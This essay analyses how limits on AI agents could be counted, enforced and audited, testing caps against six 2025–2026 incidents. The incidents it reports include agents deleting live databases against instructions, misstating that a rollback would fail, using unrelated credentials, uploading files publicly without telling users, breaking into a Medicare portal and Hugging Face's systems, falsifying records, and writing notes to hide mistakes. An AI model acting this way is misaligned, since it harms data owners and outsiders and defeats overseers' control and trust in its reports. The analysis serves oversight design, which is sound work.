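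Lowering a reporting threshold doesn't stop people from splitting payments to stay under it. In September 2026, FinCEN renewed an order that makes money-service businesses in certain areas near the Mexican border report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) adds that FinCEN encourages these businesses to report payments that look split to stay under $1,000.

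### A counting rule for agents

A similar rule for agents might read:

> Each limit has one maximum for everything agents do for a principal in any 24 hours, and another for everything they do on a single task in any 12 months. Both maximums cover every session, every copy of an agent, every agent that another agent starts, and every product the principal uses. Companies under common control count as one principal. Nobody may divide work, or help divide it, to stay below a maximum.

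"Any 24 hours" means a rolling period, so before each action the system calculates

new total = everything counted in the past 24 hours + the action now requested

and refuses or holds the action if the new total is too high. With a limit of $2,000 per calendar day, the shop's agents could pay out $2,000 at 11.50 p.m. and another $2,000 at 12.10 a.m. With a rolling limit, the system would hold the later payments until the earlier ones were a day old.

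The total for each task reveals purchases split over several days. Suppose an agent buys $19,000 of shelving in ten daily payments of $1,900. No day's total exceeds $2,000, but the task's total reaches $19,000 on the tenth day. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) similarly requires businesses that receive cash for a single transaction, or for related ones, to add up the payments over 12 months and report them once they pass $10,000.

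Such a sum can include minutes, dollars, deletions and irreversibility scores, but not access, because two logins to the same mailbox still open only one mailbox. The system should instead merge the agents' lists of permitted systems and operations and compare the merged list with the limit.

For every action, whoever applies the rule has to know:

- the amount and the time
- the principal for whom the agent acts
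- the task to which the action belongs
- which agent, if any, started this one.

Most logs record amounts and times. Identifying the principal is harder, as FinCEN found with three businesses that had the same main owner. Their bank accounts covered one another's shortfalls, and one account paid the employees of all three, so the bank had good reason to ask whether it was dealing with one customer or three. The bank could see those accounts, whereas an AI company selling model access to the same businesses might see them only as three separate customers.

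Tasks are even harder to count, because a company can describe one job as ten. An inspector could treat pieces of work as one task if they share a supplier or customer and none of them would be much use without the rest. Ten deliveries of parts for the same shelves would meet that test, but the test leaves room for argument that companies would exploit.

Adding up refunds by principal also penalises large companies. A chain of 500 shops could use up a $2,000 refund limit early in the morning. The maximum should therefore grow with something a company can't easily inflate, such as its audited sales.

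### What bunching reveals

When a rule starts to apply at a certain number, cases often pile up just below it, which economists call bunching. In France, for example, firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council (a body that represents the staff), a safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Firms with exactly 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size. About 12% of them had 49 again the next year, while 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of firms with 52 kept the same number.

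The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size increases, so the gap between that curve and the actual count shows how strongly the rule affects behaviour. Garicano and colleagues used the shape of this distortion to estimate that the duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

A regulator could use the same method on agents. Suppose it caps unsupervised runs at 60 minutes and, based on logs from before the cap, expects about 1,000 runs a month to last between 55 and 60 minutes. If the new logs contain 1,600, some of the extra 600 are ordinary compliance, because a harness that stops every agent at 60 minutes will produce many runs that end there. The regulator should therefore check what happens after those runs end. If a new session resumes the same task two seconds later without any human review, the company is probably gaming the cap.

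Inspectors can't tell from bunching which of the 1,600 runs were the extra ones, so they can use it to decide where to look but not to prove that any one company did wrong. They also need data from many companies, or from one company over a long period.

The French case matters for agents because many of the firms that reported 49 employees had more. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compared the headcounts on firms' tax returns with counts rebuilt from payroll records. The tax returns showed a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees, which disappeared in the payroll-based counts. The share of firms that reported too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two, as would be expected if they were trying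 to report 49.

Firms faced no tax penalty for a wrong headcount on a tax return, while mistakes in the payroll declarations could lead to heavy fines. Understating the headcount also helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms that had one, or had tried to elect one, rose from around 25% to 60% once the *declared* size passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues had also looked at payroll data, where they found a weaker jump in headcount but similar estimates of the cost. So the two groups disagree about how much the duties hold firms back. Both explanations of the spike are bad news for a cap on agents, because companies could either rearrange their work to fit the cap or misreport their numbers. An inspector can catch misreporting by comparing records that different parties keep, such as the agent-hours a company reports and its cloud provider's bill.

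### Six places to put a limit

Who can make such comparisons depends on where the limit sits.

| Place | What it sees | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Nothing by themselves; the model reads them with the rest of its text | Anyone who can edit the instructions |
| Harness | Every tool call, its time and any approval | The company that runs the agent, and often the user |
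| Credentials | Every request to one system under the agent's login | That system's administrator |
| Model provider | The text that goes into and comes out of the model, including requests for tool calls | The provider, or a customer who changes to another model |
| Payment network | The amount, the payee and the time of each payment | The network or the card issuer, or a customer who pays another way |
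| Outside auditor | The records and tests that the company allows | The company, by withholding records, or whoever pays the auditor |

The harness has the most information, but it belongs to the party with the most reason to avoid the limit. A payment network is much harder for the shop to influence, but it receives only "$62 to this card", which doesn't show whether the kettle was broken. An enforceable cap probably needs both the harness, to apply the detailed rule, and an outside record, to show whether the harness was on.

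Credentials fall somewhere between, depending on who runs the system they open. If the shop runs it, as with its own database, the manager who wants the agent to work faster may also be the administrator who sets its permissions. If a bank or a supplier runs it, the shop can't change the rule without asking. Where it has the choice, a shop that wants to persuade an inspector should therefore put its limits in systems that other companies run.

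An outside auditor sees only what the company lets them see, but can investigate in ways that software does not, for example by asking why a payment log has a gap on Thursday night. Audits work better when the law, rather than the company, decides which records the auditor gets. Auditors who work inside AI companies have wider access, but this arrangement creates other problems.

### What a model provider can't see

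A few model providers supply the models behind a very large number of agents, so a general limit enforced by providers could apply widely. But a harness normally sends the provider a separate request each time the model has to choose its next step. Several caps would require the provider to link these requests into sessions, which Anthropic says it has no reliable way to do on its public API.

Anthropic could not enforce a 60-minute limit there, or a limit on the agent's total for one task, because it can't tell when a run began. It can see an agent request a trade but can't determine whether anyone executes it. Anthropic also believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were evaluations, so a provider that blocked every such request would also stop a good deal of security research.

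A ban on a class of action, such as deletion, is easier to check because a single tool call may reveal a violation. But for each call, the provider sees only the tool's name and the values the model passes to it, which may not show what the tool does. The provider can also see which tools the harness offers the model, which gives a rough idea of the agent's access, but it can't see what the agent's passwords give access to.

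Supervision is also mostly invisible. In Anthropic's sample, Claude judged that 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and that 73% had a person in the loop in some way. Both figures are probably too high, as are Claude's other estimates of human involvement.

A provider could check a cap on each customer's daily token use, since it already counts tokens for billing. This would catch parallel copies of an agent that share an account, but not a customer who opens several accounts or spreads the work over several providers, because each provider sees only its own traffic.

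Anthropic can link requests in Claude Code, so a rule that relied on session data would be stricter for Claude Code users than for companies that build their own harness on the same model. Users could avoid the rule by switching to another product that runs the same model.

### Reading the code instead of watching the agent

An inspector can also examine the software around the model before the agent runs at all. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried this with AutoGen, a free framework that developers use to build agents. They score five attributes at three levels each. The lowest and highest are:

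| Attribute | Least autonomy | Most autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent can only converse. | The agent can run any code. |
| Environment | It runs in isolation, with limits on internet access, memory and computing. | It runs directly on the user's machine, with internet access. |
| Orchestration | The developer fixes the order in which agents interact. | Agents interact with no set end. |
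| Human in the loop | Agents always consult a person. | Agents never consult a person. |
| Observability | Users get a dashboard or explanations. | Nobody keeps logs. |

Most of the scores come from specific settings in the code. For example, AutoGen has a setting called "human_input_mode", which a developer sets to "always", "terminate" or "never". Another setting decides whether the agent runs inside a Docker container, an isolated environment that keeps it from directly altering the machine it runs on. An inspector can search for these settings in minutes, without giving the agent a chance to do damage.

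Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight got the highest score for actions, and seven got the highest score for the human in the loop, meaning their agents never consulted a person. Most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, but one application, Composio, consistently overrode the safer default and ran the agents' code outside the container. A regulator could look for this kind of change, since somebody had to make it on purpose.

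The researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but they scored only 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so a reviewer who searches for AutoGen's settings may miss much of what an agent can do. This is a serious weakness for a cap by class of action, which depends on knowing what an agent can do. All these figures are rough because they come from only three raters and ten applications.

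An agent can also have less human oversight than its settings suggest. An agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but if the developer has added an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay when nobody answers. In another design, one agent talks to the user while several others work in the background without consulting anyone. In either case, a company could claim that a person is in the loop, and a reviewer who checked only the human-input setting would believe it.

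Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that code can't show how an agent adapts to its users or behaves in surroundings the developer didn't foresee. Their five attributes also leave out money and reversibility. A company could show an inspector one version of its code and run another, so the inspection, like a certificate after an update, might not describe the agent in use. The method is most useful as a cheap first screen for choosing which applications to test with the agent running.

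### Agent identifiers and activity logs

Much of what outsiders can't see is hidden because requests aren't labeled. If every request carried an agent identifier, a payment processor or model provider could add up the actions that belong together. For the shop's refund, the identifier might name the shop, the agent, the task (order 8812, cracked kettle) and any other agent that started this one. An activity log would record each tool call under that identifier, with its time, its result and the name of anyone who approved it. Anthropic cites 2024 work by Chan and colleagues on identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring as ways to make agents more visible.

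Identifiers help against splitting only if they are hard to obtain in bulk. A company that can create a hundred identifiers in a minute can make one agent look like a hundred unrelated agents. Whoever issues an identifier therefore has to check who the principal is first, as a bank does before opening an account, and sign the identifier so that other services can recognise a forgery.

Identifying agents within a single company is mostly bookkeeping, since the company can number its own. It is harder when an agent deals with other organisations, because they have to agree on a format and on whose signatures to trust. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that still need work, and note that no central authority governs agents on the open internet.

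Logs need protection from the company that keeps them, because an employee who can edit the log can delete the record of a payment that broke the limit. The company could send an outside service a copy of each entry as it is made, or at least a short code calculated from the entry. If somebody changed the entry later, it would no longer match the copy or code. Neither method helps if the harness never records the action, so an inspector should still compare the log with the bank's records.

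The identifiers and logs used to check whether an agent stays within its limits can also expose private information. Suppose a woman uses one agent to order medicine, look for a divorce lawyer and book a room in another city. If the agent shows all three businesses the same identifier, they can combine their records and work out a good deal about her life. The agent's log is even more revealing, because it may contain her messages in full. Logs can also expose people who never chose to use an agent, such as a shop's customers, whose addresses appear whenever an agent looks up an order.

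A user's agents could show each business a different identifier, with only the issuer able to tell that the identifiers belong to the same person. The businesses then couldn't combine their records about her, but they also couldn't add up her agents' actions, so the issuer would have to count them. That would make the issuer a very attractive target for hackers and governments.

Another option is to give outsiders only summaries. In one pilot, Anthropic let independent researchers see aggregated usage data that had passed a legal and privacy review, but not the raw conversations. Outsiders could use such summaries to find bunching below a 60-minute cap, but an inspector would need a company's own log to prove that it broke the cap.

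A reasonable compromise is to store the totals separately from the content. The issuer or payment processor would keep only the amounts, times and identifiers needed to calculate the total. The shop would keep the messages and customer records for a fixed period, and an inspector could open the entries for a particular task if its total passed the limit or its records failed to match. The amounts and times alone could still show that the woman with the agent paid a lawyer on Tuesday, so the issuer or processor should also delete its data after a set period.

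## The units tested against incidents of 2025 and 2026

A rough test of the five units is whether a cap in each would have prevented the harm in real incidents. Across six incidents from 2025 and 2026, limits on class of action and reversibility do best on this test. A ban on payments would have prevented none of the six, and a time limit would have helped mainly with the longest.

An incident helps to choose between units only if nothing was enforcing a limit on the harmful action. If a limit existed and failed, the incident mostly shows a problem with enforcement, since the same weakness might have defeated a limit set in any unit. Here, a limit counts as enforced only if something outside the model refused the action, so an instruction in the prompt doesn't count.

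### Incidents without an enforced limit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the events company SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit that builds apps from plain-language requests. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day of the trial, he discovered it had deleted a live company database. The deletion erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", according to Fortune (2025). The freeze seems to have been an instruction to the agent, not a setting that blocked changes. It is unclear how long the agent had been running.

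The agent told Lemkin that rolling the app back to an earlier version wouldn't restore the data. Vanlightly recounts that he tried it anyway and recovered the data. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback also reverses database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test system separate from the live one. According to a post on bubbles.town, the agent ran into a credential problem and used a token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token could also delete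 live storage, and the cloud host, Railway, did not ask for confirmation.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took a single call and nine seconds. It also removed the backups stored with the database. Crane published his account the next day, so he noticed within about a day. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the lost data from off-site copies. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), gives the outage as 30 hours. This may be a mistake, because an AI wrote the entry's summary and Crane's post uses "30-hour" to describe the timeline it covers.

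OpenAI published a less harmful case in September 2026, one of six released with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. An unreleased model was asked for the names and IDs of lakes larger than five million square metres, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The model worked out the correct answer in Python but also needed a source that a browser could cite, so it uploaded its file to the internet without telling the user. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May 2026, but it is unclear how long the model ran.

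The upload didn't produce the citation, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. A list of lakes is harmless, but Mediafax also reports that another model uploaded a photo from its task to use an outside image search, which could have done real damage if the photo had been private. No control outside the models seems to have blocked either upload.

### Incidents where a limit failed

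In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts the break-in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, but how long the whole run lasted is unclear. Researchers normally use the portal for aggregate data. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal had denied the agent some information, so a limit existed.

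The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the Australian government rated the impact low.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of earlier runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. At a parliamentary inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

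The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much larger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had isolated them from the internet, and they were supposed to work separately, but they got around both limits.

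Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for many days. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

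OpenAI's staff saw warning signs well before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the responders traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run need not stop. OpenAI paused its cyber evaluations after an outage in early July and resumed them on 7 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

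### A wiki with 17,000 posts by agents

Another incident doesn't fit clearly into either group. OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective documented the posts in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

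Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June. The posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers interpret this as a sign that OpenAI's staff noticed the agents and shut them down. The known harm is the clutter and the time moderators spent removing it. It is unclear what the agents' tasks were, how long each agent ran, and whether OpenAI had tried to stop them from posting.

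### Five caps applied to six incidents

Suppose the following caps had applied beforehand, at levels meant to leave room for the intended work:

- Running time: a named person reviews a single agent's work every eight hours, and a large evaluation once a day.
- Class of action: the agent needs approval to delete live data or to put anything on a public site.
- Reversibility: the agent may make a change alone only if staff have shown that they can restore the earlier state within a day without losing later work, and no outsider can see the change first.
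- Money: the agent may make no payments, and its computing bill may not exceed twice the expected amount.
- System access: the agent's credentials and the network rules open only the systems that its task requires.

The evaluation needs its own review interval because of its size. With 20,000 agents running at once, a limit of eight combined agent-hours would require a review about every 1.4 seconds.

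In the table, "unclear" marks a cell where too little is known for a verdict.

| Incident | Running time | Class of action | Reversibility | Money | System access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit (no enforced limit) | No difference: a deletion fits between two reviews. | Stopped: deleting live data needed approval. | Stopped: a rollback would also have erased later work. | No difference: the deletion involved no payment. | Stopped: the agent could have built the app with a copy of the data. |
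| PocketOS (no enforced limit) | No difference: the deletion took nine seconds. | Stopped: Railway would have held the deletion for approval. | Stopped: a restore test would have shown that deleting the database also deleted its backups. | No difference: the deletion involved no payment. | Stopped: the task needed only the staging environment. |
| Lake file (no enforced limit) | No difference: an upload fits between two reviews. | Stopped: the upload needed approval. | Stopped: outsiders could see the file at once. | Probably no difference: nothing suggests a payment. | Unclear: the task may have needed the open web. |
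| German wiki (limit unclear) | Unclear: nobody has reported how long the agents ran. | Probably stopped: each post needed approval. | Probably stopped: outsiders could see each post at once. | Probably no difference: wikis rarely charge for posts. | Unclear: the tasks may have needed the open web. |
| Medicare (limit failed) | Reduced at best: a review might have shortened the 54-day delay. | Unclear: the break-in may have looked like an ordinary query. | Unclear: the harness would have had to recognise the disclosure in advance. | No difference: the break-in involved no payment. | No difference: the portal was a sensible source for the task. |
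| Hugging Face (limit failed) | Perhaps reduced: the attack faded after many runs ended. | Probably no difference: OpenAI had already blocked contact with outside sites. | Unclear: agents falsified some of the records that a check would use. | Perhaps reduced: a limit on computing would have ended some long runs. | No difference: this limit existed and failed. |

The class-of-action cap would have stopped all three incidents that had no enforced limit, if it had applied where the deletion or upload took effect, which in the PocketOS case was at Railway. A harness with a list of named tools might have detected only a web request to Railway and allowed it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that Crane blamed "systemic failures" at the companies that provide AI and digital services.

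Approval is also impractical when nobody is waiting for the agent's answer. The lake model was one of a huge number of internal runs, and OpenAI couldn't have assigned a person to approve requests in each one. The harness would have had to block the upload without asking for approval. That would have done little harm here, since the model already had the right answer and lacked only a citation.

Limiting system access would have stopped both deletions, but PocketOS could easily have believed that it already had such a limit. An inspector who read a list of its credentials would have seen a token for managing domains, and would have had to test the token to discover that it could also delete the live database. In the Medicare case, a list of permitted websites might not have prevented the harm, which came from what the agent did on the portal. The list might well have included the portal,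 because it publishes the kind of statistics the agent was looking for.

The result for reversibility depends on the strict wording of the cap. If the cap had required only that somebody be able to restore the data, it would have allowed the Replit deletion, because a rollback was available. It might also have allowed the PocketOS deletion, since Railway had off-site copies, even though PocketOS's customers lost reservations in the meantime.

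### What time limits would have done

The best evidence for a time limit comes from the Hugging Face attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, a day before the company locked out the remaining agents. OpenAI says that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning drove the incident. This favours a limit in tokens over one in hours.

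Long runs were particularly dangerous when the task was impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A shorter budget would have made little difference to legitimate results on those tasks, because more time was unlikely to produce a legitimate answer. It might have prevented agents from solving some of the hard but solvable ones.

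However, Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall in activity partly to the attack's poor results. Ending every run after a day also wouldn't have erased the message board, so new agents could have continued the work from there. On 19 July, agents running a different model used material that earlier agents had left.

The effect of a daily review also depends on what the reviewer decides. The responders on 27 June looked at the activity, understood part of it and let the run continue. That would have satisfied a cap that required only a review. To be more effective, the cap would have to specify findings that automatically end a run, such as any contact with an outside system by an agent that should be isolated.

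The review would also have taken a lot of work. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in AI usage on roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and sometimes took a while to notice the agents' errors. One employee could have read only a tiny sample in an afternoon. Even this investigation covered mainly one week, because OpenAI set its scope.

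People also found damage to their own systems much sooner than damage to other people's. Lemkin and Crane noticed their missing databases quickly, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The Medicare breach took 54 days to appear in OpenAI's records. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but reviewers should probably check what an agent did to outsiders as well as whether it finished its task.

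### Cases chosen because they went wrong

These incidents became known because they caused trouble, and that distorts the comparison. Spending limits look useless in the table partly because none of the six agents was deployed to buy or sell anything. They would look very effective if two of the cases were trading losses like Knight Capital's.

Four of the six also involve OpenAI's agents. That may reflect OpenAI's investigations and publicity more than its agents' behavior, since a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported similar ones in which agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also searches selectively, prioritizing cases by type and severity, as it told ITPro for *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more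 than first thought*.

Several of the incidents happened in tests or training. The Hugging Face agents had instructions to break into software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do. A shop's refund agent has no such instructions and usually lacks the skill. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a refund agent would try to get past a limit, though it is good evidence of what very capable agents can do when a limit fails.

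Hindsight also makes the caps look better. Few people would have predicted that a question about lakes would end with a file on a public website, so the need to require approval for uploads is easier to see now than it was before the incident. But nearly anyone who listed dangerous actions in early 2025 would have included deleting a live database, so the verdicts for Replit and PocketOS are more reliable than the one for the lake incident.

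Nobody has counted the harmless runs that the same caps would have interrupted, and this is the most serious gap. Incident databases can't supply the number. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page and the OECD's monitor record cases like Replit's and PocketOS's, but not the times a coding agent correctly deleted an old table.

AI companies have larger counts, but not the ones needed to calculate an incident rate. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and the company has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Dividing the number of organisations by the number of runs would give a meaningless rate, because many agents can attack one organisation, as about 700 did with Hugging Face, and the review wasn't finished. Anthropic said it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites, according to KBC's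 *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, but that finding covers only one kind of incident in one country.

One of OpenAI's six reports does include a rate. In long jobs, its models write summaries to themselves so they can continue the work later, and some summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes or other unwanted behaviour. According to Mediafax, OpenAI's monitoring found this in 2.15% of the summaries it checked while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures measure what the models wrote during training, not the harm they caused. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* includes OpenAI's warning that its reports of individual cases don't show how often misalignment occurs.

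The missing figure for how often each cap would wrongly stop a run could change the ranking of the units. Across a billion runs, a cap that wrongly stopped one in a thousand would cause a million interruptions. Anthropic's earlier estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible gives a rough idea of how many calls a reversibility cap might hold, but not how many of those would have done harm.

A company could measure this itself by running each cap for a month without enforcing it and recording what it would have stopped. Suppose the company's agents do 100,000 jobs in that month. The deletion cap would have held 40 of them, and employees later judge that two of the 40 deletions were mistakes. The eight-hour cap would have paused 300 jobs, one of which contained a mistake that a reviewer could still have prevented. The deletion cap would therefore interrupt 20 jobs for each mistake it caught,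 and the time cap 300. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically, but to compare caps, they would also need to log these ordinary jobs.

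## Combining several units in one rule

A limit in any one of the five units would not clearly have prevented the harm in all six incidents. An agent that can do several kinds of harm usually needs limits in several units. The shop's refund agent is simple enough to work through in full.

### From $60,000 to $5,000

Suppose the shop has grown, and its agent may now issue refunds of up to $200 without asking. An employee reviews its work every 30 minutes. If the agent misreads the returns policy, or a fraudster tricks it, it can issue 10 refunds a minute at the full $200. The most it can lose before the next review is

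10 refunds a minute × 30 minutes × $200 = $60,000.

The shop already limits each payment and the agent's unsupervised time, but it could still lose $60,000. Suppose it adds a cumulative limit of $5,000 between reviews, which the payment system checks before each refund. The agent reaches that limit after 25 refunds, or two and a half minutes, and then has to wait for a person, so the shop can lose at most $5,000 between reviews.

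Neither figure includes the customer table. If the agent's login can export the records of all 40,000 customers, it can do so in one call, and the payment system will show a loss of $0.

### A bound on harm before someone steps in

The first calculation is an example of a general bound:

harm before intervention ≤ rate of action × time to intervention × worst harm per action

The time runs until somebody stops the agent. If the employee takes 15 minutes to read the log while the agent keeps running, the time is 45 minutes and the possible loss is $90,000.

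Different units limit different factors:

| Factor | What limits it | Effect on the $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of action | A maximum number of tool calls per minute, across all copies | Two refunds a minute instead of 10: $12,000 |
| Time to intervention | A review interval or an expiring login | A review every 10 minutes instead of 30: $20,000 |
| Worst harm per action | Limits on the size of a payment, the class of action, irreversible actions or system access | Refunds of up to $50 instead of $200: $15,000 |

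A cumulative limit restricts the result directly, so it still holds if someone misjudges the rate or the time. But it works only for harm that the system can add up as it happens.

The bound helps little when one action can be catastrophic. If the worst action is exporting the customer table, the bound is at least as large as the harm from losing the whole table, whatever the other two factors are. Reviewing the agent every three seconds wouldn't help, because the agent can still make one call between reviews. The shop has to make that action impossible or have a person approve it first.

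The bound also assumes that harm adds up action by action. When a stranger changes a customer's email address and then asks for her last order, each step looks harmless on its own. To cover such cases, the worst harm per action would have to include what an action makes possible later, which is much harder to estimate.

If the shop can't remove a dangerous action, it can at least limit how many chances the agent has to take it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the largest number of attempts that keeps the chance of an incident below a chosen tolerance:

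maximum attempts = ln(1 − tolerance × h / e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

Here e is the chance that an attempt causes an incident, and h is the chance that an attempt ends the run for any reason, including an incident. If e is 0.1%, h is 5% and the tolerance is 1%, the agent may make up to 13 attempts. With no limit on attempts, the chance of an incident would approach 2%.

The formula holds only if these chances stay the same for every attempt. They would change if agents learned from failed attempts, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could by reading material that earlier agents had left. A 1% chance of losing the customer table is probably too high anyway, so the shop would do better to block the export.

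### A list of conditions that must all hold

Rule-writers can combine units in a list of conditions, in a table that sets the supervision for each kind of action, or in a single budget that every action draws on. A list is the simplest to enforce. The "delegation envelope" in *Toward a Science of Intent* is a list of this kind. The envelope is the set of all actions a that meet four conditions:

envelope = {a : task(a) and evidence(a) and method(a) and authority(a)}

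An action must fit what the user asked for, use permitted and current information, follow an approved procedure, and be within the agent's authority. In the paper's example, an employee's meeting moves and an agent has to rebook the trip. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same, the fare rises by no more than $200, and the flight data is less than 15 minutes old. It may not rebook an international flight alone, even if the fare rises by only $150, because all the conditions must be met.

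Often nobody can be sure that a condition holds, so the paper adds a version for uncertainty:

an action is inside the envelope if P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

R is the severity of the action, and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. A company might require 90% confidence that all four conditions hold before the agent reserves a fare, and 99.9% before it buys a ticket. If each condition is 97% likely to hold, independently of the others, the probability that all four hold is only about 89%, so the agent couldn't even reserve the fare.

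The uncertain version makes sense for designing an agent, but a cap should use the first version wherever possible, because an inspector can check whether a fare rose by $200 but not whether the agent was right to be 99.9% sure. The paper reports no tests of either version.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compared a list of mandatory conditions with a rule that adds up weighted warning signs and refuses an action when the score gets too high. In the 174 invented cases, a coding agent tried to write to a file. With its example weights, the score rule let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked and all 24 that needed a person's review. Under this rule, the absence of warnings on other points could outweigh a strong warning on one.

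When Zabolotnii adjusted the score rule in hindsight, it matched the list in every case, but only because any single warning was now enough to refuse the action. The score rule was then working as a list.

A list can also miss faults that none of its conditions cover. On 124 further cases, written by another company's model, the list let through 35 of 79 planted faults for this reason. All the cases were synthetic, so these figures are weak evidence of how often either rule would fail at a real company. But they do support the principle that a good result on one condition shouldn't make up for a failure on another.

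Zabolotnii adds two details that could be used in a cap. A condition that nobody could check counts as failed. Having a reviewer available is also a condition, so if no qualified person can answer in time, the action waits or stops.

### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers several units together. It treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. Impact depends partly on the scope of the agent's actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and whether the agent can reach sensitive data. Likelihood depends partly on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure to outside systems. IMDA launched the framework in January 2026 and published a revised version on 20 May, with an update in June.

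IMDA recommends that companies:

- give an agent only the tools and data its task needs, and enforce this with access controls instead of prompts
- require a person's approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions
- refuse an action by default if the reviewer is unreachable or no approval policy covers it
- track how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they answer, since few rejections or very fast answers may mean that they aren't reading
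- introduce agents gradually, starting with trained users or lower-risk systems.

The framework leaves the company to set the numbers and decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. For example, it suggests requiring approval for payments above a predefined amount but doesn't specify the amount. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes the framework as guidance and a "living document". Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* adds that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

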